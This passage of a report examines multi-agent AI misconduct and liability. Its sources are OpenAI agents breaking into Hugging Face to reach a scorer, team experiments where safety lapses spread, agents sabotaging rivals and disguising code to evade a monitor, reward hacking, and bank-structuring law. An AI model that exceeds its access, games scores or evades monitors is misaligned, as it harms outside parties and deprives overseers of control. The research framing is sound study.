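| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
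|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two motives, so the disagreement is about which mattered more. The software classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The emphasis on the scorer seems more convincing, because many agents already had their flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI acknowledges that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. But the two motives are hard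 to separate, since a record of another agent's attempt could contain a solution and show how the scorer had treated it.

Only 21 of the agents gave helping others as a reason, which suggests that most did not join out of loyalty to the group. The agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test, though many had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something useful.

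### How reliable the findings are

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and they made mistakes that Wijk and colleagues did not notice for some time. The team could not rule out that the analysing agents had deliberately misled them. They also did not have time to carefully check the labels assigned to motives.

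The evidence about who posted what, and the numbers of agents and messages, are more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted. The investigators traced 93 of a random sample of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that their transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the findings. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run experiments on the internal research model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behavior, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's account.

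### Where the case belongs

Of the five mechanisms, the attack mainly illustrates spread through a shared channel. PHASEONE10841 asked for a login, 38148c found one and then a weakness, and other agents turned the weakness into a large intrusion, each working from what another had posted. The agents also split up the work, but this did not hide its purpose from them, because they could read about the attack on the board.

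A lone agent might have done some of this. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, during unrelated training, agents found exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to create a repository there. It has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Individual agents also made the main discoveries in July. But through the board, each discovery reached hundreds of other agents within hours, so the attack could continue when any one agent failed or stopped.

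No human planned the attack, but many agents knowingly took part, so some agents foresaw it. The people at OpenAI did not, although some had seen warning signs weeks earlier, which matters for who is liable.

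## Why might agents behave worse in groups than alone?

The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack cannot show whether the agents that joined in would have refused alone. Researchers can study this by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team built on the same model. In these experiments, the teams have usually behaved worse. There are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

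### Four explanations

Suppose five agents, all copies of one model, inspect a warehouse and sign a joint safety report. A fire exit is blocked, which is against the law, and the report doesn't mention it. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Diffusion of responsibility: each agent would have reported the exit if it had been working alone, but left it to the others.
- Conformity: an agent noticed the exit, saw that the others had signed, and signed too.
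- Imitation: one agent discovered that skipping the exits finished the job sooner and wrote this in a shared log, and the others copied it.
- Common cause: all five misread the floor plan in the same way, and each would have done so with no other agent present.

Conformity and imitation are easy to confuse, but they suggest different tests. An agent conforms in response to how many others have done something. It imitates because the action worked for another agent, so a single example may be enough.

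| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Make one agent responsible for the exits without giving it new facts | It reports the blocked exit |
| Conformity | Keep the facts the same but change how many others appear to have signed | The agent signs more readily as the number rises |
| Imitation | Change the log so that the shortcut appears to have failed | Fewer agents take the shortcut |
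| Common cause | Run each agent alone, without the log | It still leaves out the exit |

### When safety is nobody's task

The best evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from a medical task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $108,000, more than the total budget of $100,000.

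In some runs a single agent did the whole job. In others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the teams' programs caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 with the other two models.

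An AI model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents' catch rate was 24 percentage points higher than teams'. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviors, the gap shrank to 4 points, so the behaviors account for 84% of it. The 84% figure shows only an association, because the researchers did not control which agents tested the program. They did randomly assign runs to a team or a single agent, so they can say that working in a team caused the lower catch rate.

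Their attempts to fix the problem are more informative, because one is close to the test in the table. When the manager put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, the share of cases that teams caught rose by 26 points on average, which closed the gap. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped with some models but not others.

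The most reliable remedy was to combine the safety lead with a document in which the manager set out what the whole system had to achieve. The document alone helped a little, though it barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part, so some of the improvement had nothing to do with responsibility.

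Diffusion explains much less in the second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. With four of the models, teams did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents; with Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap on the sepsis task, they did 3 points worse. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the difference, and that share was not statistically significant. On average, no agent noticed the misinformation in 93% of team runs.

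Neither task called for anything criminal. A third task came closer, because some of its imaginary clients wanted consulting proposals for evading sanctions or predatory lending. Another AI model scored the proposals and rated those from teams built on Opus 4.1 as less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. Most of the other models showed smaller gaps. All the models came from Anthropic, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other companies' agents.

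### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in those teams all served one principal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share something, as the two kettle agents share a market. They compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served every user, across 77 scenarios and with models from three developers.

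In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small to run everyone's jobs. Teams built on Anthropic's Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing, and as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Adding an agent to lead the team improved the results at every team size.

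This looks like diffusion of responsibility, and Paliskara and colleagues consider it consistent with nobody taking charge of the budget. But an agent might also stay out because others have already claimed everything available. A simulated clinic, where agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, provides clearer evidence. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient in the harder scenarios, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact 57% of the time. Telling the agents to book urgent patients that day and to act on information from other callers raised the teams' success rate from about 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

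Other failures came from message timing rather than any of the four explanations. In a setting where assistants placed group orders, one user's special request almost always reached the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before reading it. When software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

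The behavior closest to a legal wrong was interference with other people's work. In the computing experiment, agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so someone judging the team by its total output might see nothing wrong. An AI model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

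### Following the majority

In experiments, Anthropic found that groups of agents often fail to act on evidence that only one member has. Four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models 17% to 36% of the time, over 400 runs per model.

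Human groups make the same mistake. The cause may be conformity, where an agent drops its objection once the others agree. But an agent may also never mention a fact it knows because it doesn't realise the fact matters. The votes alone are not enough to tell which happened.

Agents can also trust one another too much. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned, but the reports overlapped, so it could have caught the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, while accuracy with the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical would help here, but it might also make them more likely to dismiss an agent that has the decisive fact, because that agent also contradicts everyone else.

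A group can acquire a preference that its members do not seem to have on their own. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent in a pair chose a letter, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

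When the only letters were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third round, they chose it about 56% of the time, and populations tended to settle on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to failed matches. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played the reverse, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q next only 45% of the time.

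A developer who tested a single agent with no history would have missed this. The result supports Campedelli's claim that testing agents individually cannot show how a group of them will behave. But the behavior also had a common cause, since every copy had the same lopsided reaction, and playing together produced the histories that exposed it.

To test influence directly, Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always played the other letter. With Llama 3, about one planted agent in 48 could be enough to convert everyone else, while with Llama 2, planted agents sometimes had to make up 67% of the population. These are old models, the letters had no moral significance, and the agents earned points for matching. The experiment shows that a few agents can change a group's habits, but not that they could get the others to break a rule.

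### Copying a tactic that works

The message board that OpenAI's agents used is strong evidence of imitation. An agent cannot guess a login that another agent found online, so when it uses that login after reading about it there, the tactic must have spread. It is much harder to show that a willingness to break rules spread the same way. One agent did write that it should continue because its peers were doing so, but that may have been an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

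Anderson identifies a selection problem. The agents on the board may have been easy to persuade, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. He also cites an experiment in which it was easy to prevent harmful ideas from spreading between agents, though he suspects that such spread is hard to simulate realistically.

Anderson adds that a group can behave worse than its members in two ways. Contact with the group may make each agent worse, or the group as a whole may do worse while each agent stays much the same. The sepsis teams fit the second description better, since most coders just did the part they were given. An investigator in such a case will not find an agent that corrupted the others.

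### Copies that act alike

The matching branch names in Anthropic's game-building test were one of several cases of agents making the same choice. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or betray the others, all the agents switched to betrayal at the same time, which left them all worse off.

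When a common cause leads many agents to do the same unusual thing at once, they can appear to be conspiring. A common cause also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a flaw that would affect one person in a human group may affect every copy of a model. Anderson warns that a web page or shared codebase that misleads one agent could mislead every other agent that reads it. Preventing the agents from communicating would not help. He recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from another family, which is less likely to share the flaw.

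It is hard to tell whether agents are influencing one another or acting alike because of something they share, as the refusal that spread through a shared notebook at Anthropic shows. The first agent's reasoning trace recorded discomfort with its assignment, which was to invent new ways for models to misbehave. The later agents may have followed its example or been persuaded by its reasons, but they were similar agents with the same assignment and might have refused without the notebook.

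Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that ruling out a common cause requires runs without the shared channel and logs of what each agent read before it acted. Researchers could give new agents the same assignment with an empty notebook. If those agents accepted it, researchers could then show some agents only the first agent's reasons for refusing and others only the fact that it had refused, which would separate persuasion from conformity. The case shows that agents can pass on restraint as well as misconduct. A company that stopped its agents from reading one another's notes would block both.

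### Do theories of human crime apply to agents?

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared the incidents of 2026 with criminologists' theories of why people offend in groups. They checked whether the incidents fit the pattern each theory describes, which is a weaker test than showing that the cause it proposes contributed to them.

Edwin Sutherland's theory of differential association holds that people learn crime from those close to them when they encounter more attitudes that favour breaking the law than oppose it. Social learning theory adds that people repeat what is rewarded and imitate what they see. Lemieux and Abouzeid find that techniques clearly passed between OpenAI's agents, but regard the spread of attitudes as only a hypothesis. Agents posted both encouragement and objections on the same board, and a common cause could explain why so many behaved alike. Sutherland also had close personal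 relationships in mind, whereas these agents were mostly copies of one model. Campedelli had already cautioned that machines might imitate one another far faster than people do, without guilt or empathy to restrain them.

In Robert Merton's strain theory, people turn to illegitimate means when society presses them towards a goal but blocks the legitimate route. An agent with an impossible task and a stolen login fits this description well, but Lemieux and Abouzeid rate the fit as partial because nobody has compared blocked and solvable tasks under the same safeguards. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some agents misbehaved even when their instructions were correct. A later version of the theory, in which strain works through anger and frustration, does not apply to agents because there is no basis for attributing those emotions to them.

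Routine activity theory fits best. It holds that crime occurs when a likely offender and a suitable target meet and no capable guardian is present. It takes the offender's motive for granted, so it requires no claim about what agents feel or want. At Hugging Face, the exposed logins were the target. The security software was a guardian but not a capable one, because it detected the attack but did not rate it serious enough to alert the staff on call.

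The theory fits well partly because its scope is narrow. It can show where to put a lock or an alarm, but it does not explain why an agent that might behave well alone would join an attack. Its main contribution on groups is the idea of a convergence setting, a place where potential offenders meet. The message board and the notebook were both convergence settings, so a company has a reason to watch such places even without a theory of motive.

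Self-control theory attributes crime to impulsiveness and a focus on immediate rewards. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that it does not apply to AI agents, because the agents in the incidents they examined did nearly the opposite. Anthropic's agents kept going for 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI's attack lasted for days. A theory of machine misconduct would have to explain persistence rather than impulsiveness.

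### Will agents drift away from human patterns?

Campedelli thinks theories of human crime may fit agents less well over time. Language models resemble people because they learn from text that people wrote. As companies run out of such text, they train new models on text that older models produced. Each generation would then learn partly from the last one's departures from human behavior and add its own. He represents the training data as a mixture:

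training data = α × human text + (1 − α) × machine-made text

Here α is the share of human text, which he assumes will fall. In a version with several models, each also learns from the others' output, so one model's peculiarities can spread to all of them.

Campedelli writes that he shows that this leads models away from human behavior, but his model assumes the growth in divergence, which he calls its "central hypothesis". A simple invented example shows what the result depends on. Suppose each generation adds one unit of error, and human text pulls the model back in proportion to its share:

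next distance = (1 − α) × current distance + 1

The distance from human behavior levels off at 2 units if half the text is human, and at 10 units if a tenth is. It grows without limit only if the human share falls towards zero. Developers can also discard machine-made text that makes a model worse, which would reduce the error added each time. Some drift is therefore plausible, but its size depends on figures that companies rarely publish.

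Even if Campedelli is right, drift would not explain why a team behaves worse than a single agent built on the same model, because both would have drifted equally far. Groups of agents also already differ from human teams without any drift, because they consist of near-identical copies, however much human text their model has learned from.

### Reward hacking and faulty tests

Reward hacking, which means exploiting the signal that trains or scores a model instead of doing the intended task, is a rival explanation of the incidents that does not need criminology or group psychology. On this view, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because training had taught them to pursue a score, and the test gave them impossible tasks and a way out of the sandbox. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that reward hacking explains that case at least as well as strain theory does, and that faulty test set-ups and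 unclear permissions can explain the incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They think criminology mainly adds ideas about where to intervene, such as giving an agent an approved way to report that a task is impossible.

Both the test set-up and the model affect how often agents misbehave. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI reported a hundredfold reduction in misbehavior when it used the safeguards from its products, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that it lacked permission. When Anthropic recreated its own incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%, so a faulty test cannot be the whole explanation.

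Reward hacking is also a better explanation of why an agent would cheat than of why a team would behave worse than one agent. In the sepsis experiment, the team and the single agent had the same task, model and goals, and only the organisation of the work differed. Critics could still object that the experiment made the two goals incompatible and prevented the coders from talking to one another. But adding a group chat did not reliably close the gap between the team and the single agent, which answers part of this objection.

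Researchers could test both kinds of explanation for the Hugging Face attack together by giving some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, with and without a message board, under the same safeguards. If agents with impossible tasks attacked just as often without the board, the pressure to score would be enough to explain their willingness to attack. If agents with solvable tasks joined an attack only after reading about it on the board, this would be evidence of peer influence.

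## Can a crime be split among agents so that none of them sees it?

A group of agents can break the law because each agent sees too little. Every step looks lawful, and no agent has all the facts that make their combined actions unlawful. Copying, by contrast, requires agents to see what the others are doing.

American banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and the authorities use the reports in criminal and tax investigations. Suppose a bank has an AI agent at each branch to process withdrawals. In one day, a customer withdraws $4,000 in cash at each of three branches. Each agent compares $4,000 with the reporting threshold and files nothing, although the customer has withdrawn $12,000 in total.

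None of the agents made an error, given what it knew. To notice the problem, an agent would have to know that the same customer made all three withdrawals on the same day, and that the law may count them together. Even a person who reads all three logs could miss the connection if one branch records the customer by account number, another by passport and the third by company name.

Information can also be lost when one agent delegates work to others. Suppose the customer asks a single scheduling agent for $12,000. Each cash machine dispenses at most $5,000, so the agent creates three jobs of $4,000 and sends each to a different agent. Each job contains only an amount and a place, because the other agents don't need the total to do the work. An investigator would find the total in the scheduling agent's record, whereas in the first version no record contains it.

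Splitting a task among agents can bypass their caution as well as a legal limit, because an agent can refuse a harmful task only if it recognises the harm. Campedelli lists an experiment in which agents with different specialisms delegated parts of the work and produced restricted attack code that none of them could have produced alone.

### What a company knows

The best-known American case on scattered knowledge also involves cash withdrawals. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit upheld a bank's conviction on 31 counts of wilfully failing to report them. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough repeatedly handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single lump sum of more than $10,000 in cash. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted at trial, so the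 bank was the only defendant convicted.

The trial judge had told the jury that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know from their work. If one employee knows one part of the reporting requirement, a second knows another and a third knows the rest, the bank knows all of it. Lawyers call this the collective-knowledge doctrine. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide information among their staff and should not be able to plead innocence because no single person had put it together.

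The prosecution had to prove that the bank acted wilfully as well as with knowledge. The judge told the jury that it could find wilfulness if either an employee had wilfully failed to do what was needed to file a report, or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The jury therefore could not convict on combined knowledge alone.

Unlike the three branch agents, the teller gave McDonough each sum in a single handover, and the court expressly left open what would happen if a customer made several visits in a day. An earlier case, *Anzalone* (1985), is closer to the branch agents' situation. A customer bought three checks in one day from three tellers at two branches, and nine more on other days. The court held that the bank had committed no crime because it did not know he was arranging his transactions to avoid a report. One judge thought the bank should have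 reported the three same-day purchases, but the prosecution had combined all the days into one charge, so the court did not have to decide that question.

The Treasury has since told banks to treat a customer's cash transactions on the same day as one if they total more than $10,000. The current rule applies when the bank "has knowledge" that the transactions are by or for the same person. In the example, the bank's duty to report depends on whether the information held separately by its three agents counts as the bank's knowledge.

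If the collective-knowledge doctrine applies, the bank probably does know, as long as the records identify the customer. A prosecutor would still have to prove wilfulness. The bank would look careless if it had just installed the agents and had not noticed that they could not see one another's withdrawals, but indifferent if its compliance officer had warned of this and it had done nothing for a year.

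### Objections to adding up knowledge

The Bank of New England argued that the instruction invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communications. That would turn negligence into a serious crime. If no employee understands that a report is due, it seems odd to say that the bank understood it and chose not to file.

Later courts have taken this objection seriously, especially in fraud cases. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), another federal appeals court held that courts must look for a company's intent to deceive investors in the individuals responsible for a statement, not in the combined knowledge of its staff. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), an appeals court set aside a verdict that a contractor had knowingly made false claims, because the trial court had let the jury combine what different employees knew.

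In fraud cases, it is hard to justify treating a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. For example, a sales manager advertises a heater as having no known faults, and believes it. An engineer in another city has found a fault but has never seen the advertisement. If their knowledge is combined, the company knew its statement was false, although neither person lied. Combining knowledge is easier to justify when the law requires a company to collect and report information, because bringing the facts together is part of that duty.

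Hagemann and Grinstein went further in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), arguing that the cases cited for the doctrine are mostly about companies that avoided finding out, and do not create guilt from pieces of innocent knowledge. The evidence against the Bank of New England supports their reading. The jury did not need to combine what different employees knew to conclude that somebody at the bank knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. A former teller testified that a head teller knew this and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected that he was a bookmaker, and the bank had told branches in an internal memo of May 1983 to add up a customer's transactions.

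### Does the doctrine extend to agents?

The instruction in the *Bank of New England* case concerned employees acting within the scope of their employment. An AI agent is not an employee, so a prosecutor who relied on the case would be asking a court to extend it. The court would also have to decide whether information in an agent's records counts as knowledge.

The court's reasons apply quite well to agents. It was worried that a company could escape responsibility by dividing information into compartments. A company can divide information more easily among software agents than among staff, but it can also recombine it more easily. Three tellers at different branches would have to telephone one another about every customer, whereas the bank could give its agents a shared ledger that adds up each customer's withdrawals, so failing to build one is harder to excuse.

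The argument against extending the doctrine is that agents read and write far more than employees do. If everything in their records counted as the company's knowledge, a business with thousands of agents would "know" many facts that no person had seen and no agent had connected. Knowledge would then mean almost nothing as a condition of guilt. This objection is especially strong for crimes of intent. It would be weaker if the doctrine applied only to facts that the company had a duty to bring together, such as a bank's record of a customer's cash withdrawals.

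Sharing everything would not be a good solution either, because keeping agents apart protects customers' privacy and limits the damage when an attacker gains control of one of them. In the bank example, the agents need only a running total for each customer, not access to one another's conversations. A separate program could raise the alarm when a customer's total passes $10,000.

### Businesses that lose money

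The bank example starts with a harmless request. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from ETH Zurich presented at the AI conference NeurIPS, studies how a harmless instruction to make money might lead to an illicit purchase. It links three sets of experiments, totalling 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions.

The first set of experiments put agents in charge of small businesses in a simulated supply chain. Ordinary coordination failures between agents could push a business into loss, and many businesses went bankrupt. The second set examined which tools the agents used to recover the lost money. Hollbeck and colleagues found that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them. A struggling agent's options included harmful ones, such as activity on the dark web, where illegal markets operate.

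The third set tested browser agents, which operate websites as a person would, at a simulated checkout. The interface left out the context that made the transactions illicit, and the experiment measured how readily the agents completed them. In December 2026, the researchers repeated the work with 16 newer models. Two of these were "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse.

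If one company ran all these agents, one agent would choose the dark-web tool to cover a loss, and another would see an ordinary checkout page and pay. Testing the second agent for honesty would reveal little, because it would know of nothing to conceal. The first agent's record might show what the company was buying, so the case would resemble that of the scheduling agent that knew the full $12,000.

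The hidden-context test shows whether the checkout agent can act as a safeguard, but not whether it is willing to break the law. To measure the effect of hiding the context, a researcher would have to give the same agent the same purchase with the context visible. If the agent completed 90% of purchases with the context hidden and 85% with it visible, hiding the context would matter little. If it completed only 10% with the context visible, hiding the context would be the main reason the purchases went through.

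*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested five agents that operate phones, giving each 50 tasks on real devices. The agents received the misuse instruction directly.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 48 of 50 | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 43 of 50 | Almost none |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 39 of 50 | Almost none |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 39 of 50 | Almost none |
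| GPT-5.4-medium | 3 of 50 | 38 of 50 |

A criminal would have little reason to hide the purpose from the first four agents, because they carried out most of the tasks anyway. Hiding it could make a large difference with GPT-5.4-medium, which refused about three quarters of the tasks. Splitting a task is therefore likely to matter most with agents that often refuse, and it may matter more as developers improve their models' refusals. The tasks differ from those in *Claude Coke*, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

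*Claude Coke* has other limits. It simulated the businesses and the checkout, and agents may behave differently when real money is at stake. The 53,000 decisions average more than 900 per run and are not independent, since one early loss can affect hundreds of later choices in the same run. They therefore provide less evidence than their number suggests. The results for the two abliterated models are weak evidence about the models that most companies use. The experiments make it plausible that a loss could lead to an illicit purchase, but they do not show how often this would happen in a real business.

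### When a criminal divides the work

A criminal can use the same structure on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations in a spying campaign. The Claude agents carried out subtasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions.

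Those few decisions matter a great deal in law because the people who chose the targets and approved the next stage knew what the parts were for. An agent given one subtask may have had no record of the campaign's purpose, but a prosecutor would not have to combine what separate people or agents knew. The fact that each subtask looked innocent would not help the group.

It is unclear how far criminals have adopted this way of working. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. Anthropic presents these as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (March 2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found very little use of agents or real automation, except in areas that were already heavily automated.

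Neither source settles the question. The cases Anthropic selected probably involve unusually capable groups. The study of cybercrime communities covered what ordinary offenders discuss and sell, and would probably miss a state agency that keeps its methods secret. The evidence shows that criminals can run such systems, but not that most do.

### One planted agent

A criminal can commit a crime by adding one agent to a system that others built. Suppose a dishonest employee adds a scheduling agent to the bank's network and instructs it to keep every withdrawal by certain customers below the reporting limit. The branch agents have no unlawful instructions and process the jobs they receive. An auditor who tested each branch agent would find nothing wrong and would have to ask where the jobs came from.

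A planted agent can also spread malicious instructions to other agents. Campedelli's list includes an experiment in which such instructions passed from model to model like a computer worm. This method should be easier to investigate, because the instructions appear in the records of many agents. When a planted agent only divides up work, its purpose appears in just one record, which the criminal may control.

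The bank's own guilt could depend on who planted the agent. Under the instructions in the *Bank of New England* case, an employee's wilful act within the scope of their employment counts as the bank's. An employee who set up the agent to keep profitable customers could therefore make the bank guilty. If an outsider broke in and planted it, the bank would have a much better defence, unless it had discovered the agent and left it running.

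### Agents that hire people

Agents can also give parts of a job to people they hire online. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes autonomous systems that can acquire, manage and spend resources, and such an agent could pay workers from its own funds. If it paid one person to rent a van, another to photograph a warehouse gate and a third to collect a parcel, each might reasonably think the job was ordinary, even if all three jobs were part of a burglary.

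The collective-knowledge doctrine would be of little use here because it combines the knowledge of people who work for one company, and these workers have no common employer. As with other unwitting helpers, any guilt would lie with the person who planned the burglary, if a person did plan it.

It is uncertain how often agents will plan such crimes unprompted. The crimes seem more likely to begin with a vague request from a user, and some users would have reason to be vague so that they could deny knowing what the agent would do. An investigator may also struggle to find the user. Csernatoni and Pawlak discuss a data leak from a network of AI agents, which showed that 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each. They warn that tracing who is accountable becomes much harder when machines act on this scale for a small number of people.

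### What planning changes in law

Planning can turn a set of lawful steps into an offence. Under American law, a customer who divides cash transactions to avoid a bank's report commits an offence called structuring. The customer can be guilty even if the money was lawfully obtained and every teller is honest. Rule changes published in April 1987 included civil penalties for structuring, according to a notice from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges, as in *United States v. Aversa*, which concerned two customers convicted of structuring.

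To convict a customer of structuring, prosecutors must show that the customer meant to evade the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required them to prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

People who plan the split together may also be guilty of conspiracy. In one case published by Justia, a Pittsburgh investment company, three of its executives and a corporate customer were convicted at trial of conspiring to obstruct the collection of information about large cash transactions.

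The records of the three branch agents could therefore be the same in very different legal situations. The table assumes that the withdrawals happen on one day and that the bank files no report.

| Why there were three withdrawals | Where the whole is visible | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The customer happened to need cash three times | Nowhere, until someone adds up the records | No structuring. The bank's liability depends on what it knew and whether it was wilful |
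| A scheduling agent divided the request because of machine limits | The scheduling agent's record | No structuring. It is harder for the bank to say it did not know |
| The customer wanted to avoid a report | The customer's plans and any instructions they gave | Structuring by the customer. The bank's liability still depends on its own knowledge and wilfulness |
| A bank employee set up an agent to avoid reports | The employee's instructions and the planted agent's record | A crime of intent by the employee, and perhaps by the bank |

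The case is harder when an agent chooses the split for an illicit reason that nobody gave it. Suppose the customer tells a personal AI agent to "get me $12,000 in cash with as little fuss as possible". The agent reads about the reporting rule, decides that a report would add fuss, and books three withdrawals of $4,000. Its reasoning trace includes the aim of avoiding a report, which is the purpose that makes structuring a crime, but the customer may never have heard of the rule. The charge against the customer should fail unless a prosecutor can show that the customer meant to avoid a report.

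## How do rivalry and fast reactions between agents turn into unlawful damage?

Agents can do damage by working against each other, or by reacting to one another so quickly that no person can step in. Each agent may have a lawful instruction, but the harm grows because every move prompts the next.

### Three agents and one program

In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents sabotaged one another over a shared codebase. Three copies of the same model, each on a separate machine, were given the ordinary job of translating a Python program into another language, but each was assigned a different language. The program ran on its own virtual machine, and none of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic based the set-up on behavior it had seen in real use. It watched the agents for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

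When an agent put its own version into service, it displaced another agent's. Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's processes, wrote scripts to keep stopping them automatically, and disabled one another's accounts. Some disguised their code as a rival's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

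A run could end when one agent locked the others out by force, when all but one gave up, or when the agents reached a truce. Some runs never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

The truce rate measures how the runs ended, not how much damage the agents did first. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked out the others and only later restored their access and made peace. Agents that reached a truce often removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to decide.

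In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest over which version performed best. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. If those users had been three separate customers, two would have received nothing because of a deal they had never heard of.

The experiment guaranteed a conflict, because one program could not end up in three languages. It therefore shows how Anthropic's models behave once their goals clash, but not how often that happens in practice. It also shows that the harm required interaction, since an agent working alone would have had no rival to sabotage.

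### Full rights on someone else's computer

Anthropic owned all the machines in the experiment, so the agents harmed no outsider. Suppose instead that a museum hires two contractors to improve its ticketing system, and each uses an agent. If one contractor's agent breaks into the other contractor's own computers, that is plainly an intrusion.

It is harder to say what the law prohibits if the museum has given both agents full administrator rights on its server and the first agent uses those rights to lock out the second. The museum may not have authorized the lockout, even though the first agent's access rights made it possible.

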